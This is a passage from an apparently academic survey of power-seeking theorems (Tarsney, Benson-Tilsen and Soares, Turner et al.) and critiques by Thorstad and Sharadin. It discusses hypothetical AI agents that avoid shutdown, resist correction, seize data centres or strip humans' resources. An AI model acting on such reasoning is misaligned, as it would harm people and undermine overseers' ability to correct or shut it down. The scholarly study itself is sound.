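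An agent that no longer exists can only "do nothing", so it has a single lottery. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so the survivor's option set contains that lottery and usually many others. He admits that this is somewhat idealized. A robot's owner may put off buying a better one while the old one sits idle in a cupboard. If the old robot wants its owner to have the better model, its destruction could bring about something that its idleness could not, and Proposition 1 would not apply.

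The argument about information is closely related to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability that takes more evidence into account, if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. One of her examples was a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which he can do only if the weather is fine.

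To put numbers on the example, suppose fine weather and rain are equally likely, the trip is worth 10 if it is fine and −6 if it rains, and staying at home is worth 0. Without a forecast, the photographer should go, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. If he can check a perfectly reliable forecast for free, he will go only when it is fine, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. In general, a person without the evidence has to choose the act that is best on average, while a person with it can choose the best act for each thing the evidence might show. Good's theorem is that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima:

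max over acts of Σ P(e) × EU(act | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × [max over acts of EU(act | e)].

The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. A photographer who would enjoy the trip even in the rain gains nothing from the forecast.

In Tarsney's terms, the forecast enlarges the photographer's option set. He can still ignore the forecast, so he keeps every lottery he had, but he can now also go only if it is fine, or go only if it rains. Going only if it rains is no use to him but would suit someone who wanted to test a raincoat, so the forecast adds options for people with different goals.

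Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that free information can still do harm. Suppose you like suspense and so would rather read a crime novel than a biography. If you first find out who the villain is, you will choose the biography and be worse off. In another case, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would take if you had no evidence about them. A stranger offers you a note that names the box with the dollar and is 90% likely to be right. You can expect to get the dollar if you ignore the note, but if you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff will be 90 cents.

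Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips but would give up many of them to avoid learning something. It will soon have the chance to hand over one paperclip. Infallible predictors have already given it 100 paperclips if they predicted that it would hand one over, and none if they predicted that it wouldn't. Unless it gives them 90 paperclips now, they will tell it what they predicted. The agent chooses whichever option it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it knows the prediction, it will keep the last paperclip, because handing it over would no longer give it evidence about the 100. The predictors will have foreseen this, so it gains nothing. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand one over, because doing so is evidence that it has the 100, and it gains 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. So if it plans ahead and can't bind its later self, it will give up the 90 paperclips to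 avoid learning the prediction.

None of these cases contradicts Propositions 1 and 2. A reader who knows the villain can no longer read the novel in suspense, so the option set doesn't simply grow. In the other cases, people predict what the agent will do and respond in advance, whereas chance events in Tarsney's trees have fixed probabilities. The cases are still a reason for care in applying the results to AI systems, because a developer who tests a program before deciding what to entrust to it is also predicting, fallibly, what it will do.

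Tarsney is most cautious about resources. If an agent can leave its money unspent, and having it makes no other difference, then money takes no options away. Interiority also requires that money improve the agent's chances of getting every outcome it might want, which Tarsney says involves "quite a bit of idealization". The theorem is a priori, but applying it to money requires the empirical premise that money does this in the agent's particular environment.

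He also concedes that real agents rarely if ever face two options that inclusion or interiority can rank, because almost every choice rules something out. Whatever an agent gives up to gain power is part of the final outcomes, so an agent that spends a year getting rich loses the lotteries in which it spent that year doing something else. Interiority fails even more easily, because if an agent can already rule out even one outcome for certain, no other position can beat its own in this sense. Tarsney replies that idealized results can still be informative. Good's theorem is a fair example, since it assumes free information and no information is literally free.

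### Trading one option for another

To allow for trade-offs, Tarsney now requires only that the larger option set would contain the smaller one's lotteries after some relabelling of the outcomes. For example, a menu of apples, pears and plums shares nothing with a menu of bread and cheese, but relabelling bread as apples and cheese as pears would make the second menu part of the first. Since a random agent is as likely to love bread as apples, it is at least as likely to choose the fruit menu as the other one. This is the positive half of Proposition 3, that *permuted inclusion* is weakly convergent.

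Power in this sense isn't strictly convergent, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen the larger set anyway. In Tarsney's counterexample, one position offers a single lottery over outcomes A, B and C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 respectively. The other offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the single lottery into the first of these two, so the position with two lotteries counts as more powerful. But C has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers A or B. An agent that prefers A chooses the single lottery, while one that prefers B chooses the position with two and would do so even without the second lottery.

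By Proposition 4, strict convergence returns if the relabelled set lies in the interior of the larger one. A few agents will still choose the smaller set. Suppose the weaker position gives outcome A a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, while the stronger position allows any lottery in which A has a probability of at most 0.5. An agent that cares only about A will stay in the weaker position, but a random agent is more likely to move than to stay.

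| What counts as a larger option set | Weakly convergent | Strictly convergent | Absolutely convergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interiority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permuted inclusion | Yes | No | No |
| Permuted interiority | Yes | Yes | No |

### Why no measure of power ranks everything

All four notions leave many pairs of positions unranked. A complete ranking would be more useful, and a number for how much power each position confers would be better still. But Proposition 5 is that there is no complete ranking, numerical or otherwise, in which random agents tend to go for the higher-ranked position.

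An example with three outcomes shows why. In the *veto* position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other two then have probability 1/2 each. In the *boost* position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, and the other two then have probability 1/5 each. An easy-to-please agent dislikes only one outcome, while a hard-to-please agent likes only one.

| Agent | Utilities of the three outcomes | Veto | Boost | Choice |
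|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 | Veto |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | Boost |

Suppose 99% of agents are hard to please, each liking just one outcome, which is equally likely to be any of them, and the remaining 1% have utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. This distribution meets all of Tarsney's conditions, and at least 99% of its agents choose boost. If 99% are easy to please instead, at least 99% choose veto. A complete ranking must place veto higher, place boost higher, or rank them equally. Placing veto higher is wrong for the first distribution, and placing boost higher is wrong for the second. Ranking them equally is wrong for both, because agents would have to be equally likely to choose either. So no complete ranking is even weakly convergent. The same construction works for any larger number of outcomes.

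One natural measure of power, which Tarsney mentions as a possibility, is the highest probability an agent can give to an event, averaged over all events. With three outcomes there are eight events, including the impossible one and the certain one, and the measure is about 0.69 for veto and 0.65 for boost. Veto therefore gives more power by this measure, but every hard-to-please agent would turn it down.

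More generally, if an agent's best outcome has utility 1 and its worst has utility 0, it prefers veto when it values the middle outcome at more than 1/3. If the utilities are independent and uniform, two thirds of agents meet this condition. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing how demanding the agent's goals are likely to be, which Tarsney's conditions for ignorance leave entirely open. He concludes that any notion of power derived purely from first principles will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

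This is a serious problem for the claim that power helps with most goals "almost by definition". If power were a single quantity that helped with most goals because of what the word means, the distribution the goals came from would not matter. Proposition 5 is also good evidence that the subject isn't empty, because it refutes a plausible version of the thesis.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks that prediction becomes possible again when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can have its favourite outcome, so no other position can be better for it. The easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents disagree about veto and boost, but absolute power would leave each of them at least as well off as either. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries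 makes only a small difference to expected utility. If an agent's best outcome has utility 1 and its worst 0, the ability to get any outcome with probability 0.99 gives it an expected utility of at least 0.99.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on what it already has. The hard-to-please agent with a boost expects 3/5, so it should accept up to a 40% chance of its worst outcome for a 60% chance of absolute power. The easy-to-please agent with a veto already expects 1, so it should accept no risk. Tarsney allows for this, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most expected utility maximisers unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very serious drawbacks. He contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which even the most powerful people have nothing like absolute power, and seeking more is risky and rules out a quiet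 private life. If future AI agents live in such a world, we may learn relatively little from his results about what they will do.

An agent might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Tarsney accepts that if such aversions can be arbitrarily strong, then no goal is absolutely convergent. He suggests that the other two grades of convergence may still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent should think it no more likely to be averse to power-seeking than attracted to it. That is reasonable for a random agent. But developers who train a system to respect human control are trying to make the aversion more likely, and Tarsney grants that real AI agents might predictably have it.

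One agent can also have absolute power without anyone else having less. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would go along with any other toppings that one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't defer, one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves it to future work to determine when agents with most goals would have reason to disempower others.

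## A model of resource gathering and the meaning of "helps"

Tarsney's theorems are about options, and applying them to money or energy takes considerable idealization. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. The model can also include people who live where the resources are, so it can represent an agent taking what someone else was using. Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and wanted to turn Omohundro's informal argument into mathematics. They warn that anyone who already finds his argument obvious will find their theorems trivial too.

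### How the model works

The universe consists of several regions, each of which is in some state at any given time. The agent has a pool of resources, which can include anything from energy to a manufacturing technique. At each step:

1. The agent sends some of its resources to the regions and keeps the rest.
2. In each region, it chooses an action that the resources there make possible. It can always do nothing, which requires no resources.
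3. Each region moves to a new state, which depends only on its old state and the agent's action there.
4. Each region returns resources to the pool, perhaps more than the agent sent and perhaps fewer.

The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state, and it follows whichever strategy makes this sum largest. It is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to every final state of that region. Anything it does in such a region can only be a means to something elsewhere.

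A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that gives back everything it uses and at some point brings in something new. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region h. Let u be the most utility it can get elsewhere without taking anything from h. Suppose also that a cheap lunch in h, using only resources that would otherwise sit idle, would supply what the agent needs for a plan b elsewhere. The main theorem is then:

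if U(b) > u, every optimal strategy takes something from h.

This result holds because the agent can carry out b and the cheap lunch together and get U(b) elsewhere, and nothing that happens in h affects the total. A strategy that takes nothing from h gets at most u elsewhere, which is less than U(b), so it can't be optimal.

A further theorem covers agents that do care about h. The condition becomes U(b) > u + Δ, where Δ is the difference between the agent's utilities for the best and worst states of h. For example, suppose an agent wants to light lamps in a town. Its own fuel will light five, and peat from a nearby bog would light three more, so u = 5 and U(b) = 8. If it doesn't care about the bog, it will dig. If it values an intact bog at 2 and a dug-up one at 0, it will still dig, because 8 is more than 5 + 2. If it values the intact bog at 4, it does better to leave the bog alone, with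 a total of 9 instead of 8.

The theorem assumes that resources help. Its condition, U(b) > u, means that resources from h would let this agent do better than it otherwise could, which is the weak thesis for one agent and one region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if this condition holds, the agent will act on it. Their theorem therefore derives a limited form of the pursuit thesis from the weak thesis. The theorem is a priori, but whether the bog contains usable peat is an empirical question.

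The theorem also doesn't establish anything about most goals, because the model has no distribution over goals and so can't be used to determine how many agents would find that U(b) > u. MIRI's announcement of the paper, Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, nevertheless described it as being about strategies that tend to be useful "for most possible ends". However, if a cheap lunch in h requires no resources, every agent that is indifferent to h has at least one optimal strategy that takes something from h, though it may have other optimal strategies that leave h alone.

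### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which every region is a row of *m* symbols, each a 1, a 0 or an X. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which permanently turns that symbol into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible at the end, though it may value 1s in some regions more than in others.

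Suppose people live in region h, and the agent values 1s everywhere except in h. If the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the symbols in h, or all but one. To see why, suppose the agent stops with two symbols left in h. If there is still a 0 elsewhere, it could burn one of the two and turn that 0 into a 1. If there isn't, it must have burned something outside h, because the symbols it burned in h were too few to change all those zeros. It would have done better to spare that symbol and burn one in h instead, using the other to turn the spared symbol into a 1 if necessary.

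The supply of zeros matters. If h is 101 and the only other region is 011, the agent needs to burn just one symbol in h to fill the other region with 1s, and it has no use for the remaining two.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that this agent does not leave region h alone, whatever its values are. This is true in the toy world, where an agent can value only 1s, but their general model allows any utility function for a region. The table below gives a best outcome for each of three agents when h starts as 101, the only other region starts as 000, and each 1 in the other region is worth 1 unit of utility.

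| What the agent values in h | h at the end | Other region at the end | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | XXX | 111 | 3 |
| Each 1, at 2 apiece | 111 | XX1 | 7 |
| h staying exactly as it was, at 10 | 101 | X10 | 11 |

The agent that values 1s in h spends resources on the region but still overwrites it, which is bad for the residents if they valued their 0. The agent that wants h to stay as it was leaves it alone. So the conclusion depends on what the agent wants for h, and merely caring about h isn't enough to protect it.

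### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem depends mainly on four assumptions. Each is at least partly a claim about the world, so evidence could count against applying the theorem, even though it couldn't count against the theorem itself.

| Assumption | Definition or claim about the world? | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resources from one region are useful in another | The shared pool is part of the model. Whether a real resource can travel is a claim about the world. | U(b) is no higher than u, so the agent gains nothing by taking the resource. |
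| Taking them costs little | A cheap lunch is cheap by definition. That one exists is a claim about the world. | The theorem doesn't apply, and the agent has to weigh the gain against the price. |
| The agent is indifferent to the region | A claim about the agent's goals | The gain has to be larger than Δ for the theorem to apply. |
| Nobody resists | The model rules out some kinds of resistance. That real people would not resist is a claim about the world. | Taking may bring in less than trading, or cost more than it brings in. |

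Benson-Tilsen and Soares's definition of a cheap lunch requires every single action to give back the resources it used. Their own example, solar panels, doesn't meet this requirement, because the energy used to build a panel is only returned later. One could relax the definition to allow for later returns, but then it would matter whether the agent can wait. The model also lets the agent act in every region at once, so gathering resources in one never distracts it from another. It therefore leaves out Gallow's reason for not trying to become a billionaire, which is that it would take up too much of his time.

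To argue that cheap lunches exist on Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. The living matter therefore holds about ten days' worth of sunlight. That is little energy for an agent that can harvest the whole solar system, and the physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave us alone. The theorem reveals a gap in this argument, since an indifferent agent can use both Earth and the asteroids. In a later post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that the relevant question is whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract it.

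An indifferent agent also has no reason to hold back merely because it would lose little by doing so. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares sparing humanity to keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house. You could easily keep one, but you almost certainly don't.

The small size of the gain matters much more if the agent is not quite indifferent. In the comments on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. If utility is proportional to resources, and everything the AI could otherwise get is worth 1, then U(b) − u is at most 0.000000001. An AI that valued human survival at more than that would do better to let people live. Soares replied that an AI might well care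 slightly about something rather like humans, but might then build an optimised substitute. In the Bit Universe, this is the agent that turns 101 into 111. Christiano and Soares disagree about what an AI would care about, so both could accept the theorem.

The assumption about resistance is partly built into the model. If people in h would burn their crops when attacked, the model can represent this as a lower yield from h. But it can't represent them raiding the agent's factories in another region, because the state of each region depends only on what the agent does there. Other writers, including J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, had argued that AI systems would behave well because trade and cooperation are also useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that their agent would trade only as long as trade yielded more than force. If trading with a region would bring in 10 units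 of resources and seizing it would bring in 25, the agent would seize it unless the residents could destroy more than 15 units first.

The principle of comparative advantage doesn't change this. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, but as Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, this doesn't mean that trading with people is more profitable than taking their land.

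### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, compares an indifferent agent to himself grinding coffee beans. He cares little for the beans' welfare and grinds them every morning, so it is no surprise that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat us badly. The case of an agent that does care about us seems to him equally familiar. Anyone who cares about several places will sometimes move resources between them, as governments do. An argument for catastrophe would need the agent to find a transfer that both permanently disempowers humanity and seems worthwhile to the agent. The theorem is much weaker, since taking a single lump of peat counts as taking something from the bog.

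This is a fair criticism of the paper's broader conclusions. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares were also answering people who thought that indifference and abundance together would keep us safe. A simple theorem is enough to refute that view, which is useful even though it doesn't establish that we are in danger.

Thorstad also points out that the weight on h presumably comes from the agent's human designers, who could make it large. The agent would then look for opportunities to move resources into h. The Bit Universe partly answers this point, because a large weight on the wrong thing gives the residents 111 when they wanted 101. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. But as Thorstad notes, neither claim follows from their theorems, so they still need to argue that designers would get the utility function wrong.

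Thorstad also objects that simple fixes might work. For example, the agent could estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². Suppose a harmless act has utility 5 and γ = 0.99, and a terrible one has utility 100 and γ = 0.01. Multiplying by γ gives 4.95 and 1, so the agent chooses the harmless act. If the terrible act's utility is 1,000, multiplying by γ gives it 10, and the agent chooses it. Multiplying by γ² instead gives 4.9 for the harmless act and 0.1 for the terrible one, so the agent chooses the harmless act again. But if the terrible act's utility is 100,000, the agent chooses it even with γ². So this fix needs a limit on utility. Thorstad suggests such a limit as a separate remedy, along with ignoring acts whose γ is too low. Either could work here if the agent's estimates of γ were good.

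Finally, he objects that the agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but has crude preferences and no sense of why stripping a region might be wrong. Crudeness is a problem for the Bit Universe more than for the theorem, where each region's utility function can be as complicated as you like. But the theorem is limited in a way that supports his point about morality, since utility depends only on the final states and adds up across regions. An agent that objects to theft as such doesn't fit the model unless the state of a region includes a record of the theft, and an agent that cares about fairness between regions doesn't fit at all.

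The model also assumes an agent that always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this is unrealistic and that their results may have little bearing on what a limited algorithm would find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that free options never hurt mathematically, but that this does not guarantee a trained system will use them well.

### What counts as helping

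So far "help" has meant raising expected utility or the chance of success, but that leaves the baseline for comparison unspecified. Sharadin thinks Bostrom's argument depends on this baseline. He reads Bostrom as needing the premise that trying to acquire extreme levels of physical resources would *promote* almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have, and he argues that this premise fails on both of the main philosophical accounts of promotion.

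On the probability-raising account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than some baseline. Behrends and DiPaolo (2016), in *Probabilistic promotion revisited*, reject the three baselines they find in the literature. Sharadin explains what is wrong with three candidates by telling the story of Artie, who wants an academic job and then tenure:

- **Doing nothing.** Artie will get the job unless he does something to annoy the committee. Doing nothing is the way to get it, but doing nothing can't be better than doing nothing.
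- **Not doing the act in question.** Artie will get the job if he writes to either the chair or the dean, and if he doesn't write to the chair he will write to the dean. Writing to the chair guarantees him the job but doesn't raise his chances, because he would have got it anyway.
- **The chance beforehand.** Artie will probably publish regularly, so his chance of tenure is already about 91%. Publishing only now and then would give him a 75% chance. By this baseline it counts against his goal, even though never publishing would leave him with almost no chance.

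The solution Sharadin favours comes from Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*. They hold that an act promotes a goal only as compared with another act. In terms of probability, doing A rather than B promotes goal G if

P(G | A) > P(G | B).

Publishing now and then promotes Artie's goal rather than never publishing, but not rather than publishing regularly.

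An example with computing power shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose an agent wants to finish a weather forecast by six o'clock. It has a 5% chance with its own laptop, 95% with ten computers, and 99% with ten thousand. It is certain to get ten computers if it rents them. It could instead try to seize a data centre with ten thousand, which has a 90% chance of success and leaves it with only the laptop if it fails. If it tries to seize the data centre, its chance of finishing on time is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 5% = 89.6%.

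| Comparison | Chance of finishing | Does it promote the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to seize ten thousand rather than using the laptop | 89.6% against 5% | Yes |
| Trying to seize ten thousand rather than renting ten | 89.6% against 95% | No |
| Having ten thousand rather than having ten | 99% against 95% | Yes |

Sharadin argues that the premise is true only on a harmless reading. Extreme resources do promote almost any goal compared with no resources, but agents will rarely have to choose between those two. He suggests we could even make sure they never do by giving every agent a basic income. He compares the premise on the harmless reading to saying that a man called Brett has reason to cook and eat people, then adding that you meant rather than cook and eat poison. The worrying comparison is between extreme and moderate resources, where the premise fails for many goals, such as buying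 a stick of gum.

The gum example is open to doubt. The price might have gone up to $1.05, so a person with a million dollars has at least a slightly better chance of getting the gum than a person with one dollar. Sharadin has a stronger reply. Like Gallow, he distinguishes having resources from pursuing them, and he applies this distinction even to open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources may always be useful.

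How well this reply works depends on the agent's abilities. In the forecast example, trying to seize the data centre becomes better than renting ten computers once it succeeds more than about 96% of the time. A superintelligent agent might be that reliable. Sharadin also replies that nobody has shown that most of the goals such agents will have are open-ended. This is a serious gap in an argument about almost any goal. But Bostrom wrote of "a wide range of final goals", which could include many open-ended goals without including most goals.

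The contrastive account identifies the comparison that someone defending the alarming conclusion has to win, but it doesn't by itself count against that conclusion. The result of that comparison depends on the agent's goals, alternatives and chances of success. Benson-Tilsen and Soares already make a demanding comparison of this kind, because u is the best the agent can do without taking anything from h. If what the agent already has is enough, U(b) is no higher than u and their theorem doesn't apply.

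A more permissive account makes the premise easy to defend but almost uninformative. Elson (2019) holds that an act promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than some alternative would. Trying to seize the data centre then promotes the forecast just because using the laptop would be worse. Renting ten computers also promotes it, and the agent has more reason to do that. Knowing that an act promotes a goal in this sense therefore helps little in predicting whether an agent will choose it.

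On the fit-based account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If someone wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain she counts promotes her goal. Because the account doesn't use probability, it can handle goals that are impossible to achieve, whose probability is always zero. Sharadin argues that extreme resources don't promote most goals in this sense, because owning a warehouse full of counting machines doesn't mean that any more sand has been counted.

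That is true, but by the same reasoning, buying a train ticket to Vienna doesn't help you get there, because it doesn't put you any closer. Yet buying the ticket is an ordinary example of helping. An account of promotion that leaves it out isn't a good test of whether resources are useful as means. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the fit-based account usually combine it with probability. Sharadin and Dellsén do so by averaging the fit over an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The ticket then counts as helping, compared with staying at home without one, and the counting machines can too, compared with counting by hand.

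## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares leaves open what most agents would do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on this paper's model. Turner and colleagues were responding to people such as LeCun and Zador, who suspected that worries about power-hungry machines come from imagining machines as human. Their result does not depend on machines having human-like instincts.

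### A robot at a fork

The theorem, like Russell's coffee problem, is set in a Markov decision process with finitely many states. A reward function sets the reward for visiting each state and stands in for the agent's goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's patience, so a reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

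Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or go through a door into a hallway. From the hallway it can enter any of three rooms, but it can never leave a room once inside. Nobody knows the robot's goal, so let each state have a reward drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A very patient robot cares almost entirely about where it ends up. The four possible end states (off or in one of the three rooms) are equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off is optimal for 1/4 of goals and going through the door is optimal for the other 3/4.

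Switching off is optimal for a fraction 1/2 − γ/4 of goals, so a more patient robot should switch off for fewer of them. With γ = 0.5, the fraction is 37.5%. A robot that cares only about the next step should switch off for half of goals, because it compares the off state with the hallway and ignores the rooms.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward per step that an agent could get from there, if it acted optimally, across the goals it might have:

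POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over the distribution of goals. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, which the agent can't change because it is already there. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. The off state has a power of 1/2, because the robot gets one random reward forever. The hallway has a power of 3/4, because the robot gets the best of three. Going through the door therefore counts as seeking power.

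### Counting permutations

These figures depend on the distribution. If the robot were certain to have the goal of being off, with a reward of 1 for that state and 0 for every other state, the off state would have a power of 1 and the hallway a power of 0. Turner and colleagues point this out and define "most" in a way that doesn't rely on any one distribution.

They take a reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the robot's reward is 4 for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for the three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states. The off state gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the shuffled goals, which the door wins by 18 to 6. They shuffle distributions over goals in the same way. (Tarsney, who relabels outcomes for a similar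 purpose, acknowledges close parallels with their definitions.)

The two general theorems both require one set of options to contain a *copy* of another. A larger set contains a copy of a smaller one if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one.

1. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, then at least as many permutations give the first state more power as give it less.
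2. If one action leads to a region whose options contain a copy of those in the region another action leads to, and the agent has no other way into either region, then at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second.

Both results hold for every starting distribution and every level of patience. The proofs pair each goal that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger set, made by swapping the rewards of the matching states. Goals that favour the smaller set can therefore never outnumber those that favour the larger one.

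The copy requirement is hard to meet because the options have to match step by step. The fork doesn't meet it for the second theorem, since the robot can reach the off state in one step but needs two to reach a room. Turner and colleagues call a further theorem their main result. It applies to very patient agents and compares only the places where they can settle, so it does cover the fork. A corollary is that such agents tend not to settle in any particular state if they could settle in others.

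The corollary applies to the three rooms as well as to shutdown. Each room is optimal for only 1/4 of goals, so most patient robots would avoid settling in any given room. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Most goals would have it settle somewhere else, but it may still pass through the centre on the way. Once shut down, it can't go anywhere else, so any goal that has it end up elsewhere requires it to avoid shutdown. For the same reason, when a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man on the left, most reward functions favour going right, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

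### Why the result is not a tautology

Turner and colleagues reject the intuition that agents with a range of goals would seek power simply because power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their counterexample, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of goals.

A one-way street with three houses produces the same numbers. A very patient agent can enter at house 1 or house 2 and settle in any house it reaches, but it can't turn back. Its power is 3/4 at house 1, where it can still choose among three houses, and 2/3 at house 2, where it can choose between two. But it should enter at house 1 only if that is its favourite, because entering there wastes a step if it prefers one of the others.

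The claim that "optimal policies tend to seek power" is true in some environments and false in others, so it is not true by definition, even with power defined as average success. The theorems identify a class of environments in which it is true. They are a priori, like Tarsney's, but whether a real machine's environment belongs to that class is an empirical question.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that the result is too easy to reverse. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the robot can move around in but never leave, and in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, the robot at the fork now has 13 possible end states. If rewards are independent and the robot is very patient, one of the ten harmless states is best for 10 in 13 goals (about 77%), compared with 25% for the harmless option before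 the change.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could remove the threat by telling agents about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see the ten dreams as similar and value them about equally. Thorstad finds the second reply more plausible, but it means that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

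The table shows how much depends on which states the agent's goals tell apart.

| End states and their rewards | Harmless side is best for |
|---|---|
| One off state and three rooms, all independent | 1/4 of goals |
| Ten dreams and three rooms, all independent | 10/13 |
| Ten dreams that always share one reward, three independent rooms | 1/4 |
| Ten dreams that share one reward, three rooms that share another | 1/2 |

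Counting permutations doesn't avoid the problem. A robot that values every dream at 0 and the rooms at 3, 2 and 1 has no interest in Dreamland and will go through the door. But in 10 out of 13 permutations of its rewards, the 3 goes to one of the dreams. Those permutations describe robots that care a great deal about having one particular dream, and the theorem gives each of them the same weight as the original robot.

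By itself, the theorem is about a set of states that a modeler has chosen. It is informative about agents only if their goals distinguish between those states in roughly the way the model does. A defender might say that being off really is a single state. That seems right for a machine that cares only about its own experiences, but one that cares about clean floors would distinguish between being off while a better robot cleans and being off while nobody does.

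A robot that is off can't choose which of those two futures comes about, whereas a robot in Dreamland can still choose among its dreams. The Dreamland objection is therefore consistent with the idea that agents benefit from having more options. It refutes the idea that this must make them dangerous, because the extra options can all be harmless.

### Would an agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad's other main objection is that one can learn little about what an agent will do from permutations of its values. He describes an agent that can switch itself off, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It values being off at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two states in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. The agent acts on these values, so it will switch itself off, whatever other permutations of them would favour. Swapping two of the numbers can produce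 an agent that prefers one of the rooms. If the agent is very patient, about 72% of all permutations favour a room, about 19% favour switching off, and the rest are ties.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, also reads the theorems as claims about goals in general and "not facts about any fixed agent". They predict what an agent will do only if we also assume that it could easily have had one of the permuted goals. Thorstad replies with an example from his own life. When he meets an old lady at a crossing, he values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping is the best of the four in only a quarter of the permutations, the same fraction as for switching off at the fork. Yet he does not help her by luck, and thinking of more crimes would not make him more likely to commit one.

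This is persuasive about Thorstad, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Whether it is persuasive about AI systems depends on how well training shapes their values. He argues that training would shape a superintelligent system's values well enough, but his example can't establish that. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that weighting every permutation equally is a choice, and that some permutations may be more likely than others. They also accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

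They sometimes drew stronger conclusions than this caution allows. They wrote that agents of the kind they studied "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Turner (2022) wrote in his doctoral dissertation that an agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. Going from "most goals" to "very probably" assumes that real agents' goals resemble a random draw.

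### Ngo's doubt and the later theorems

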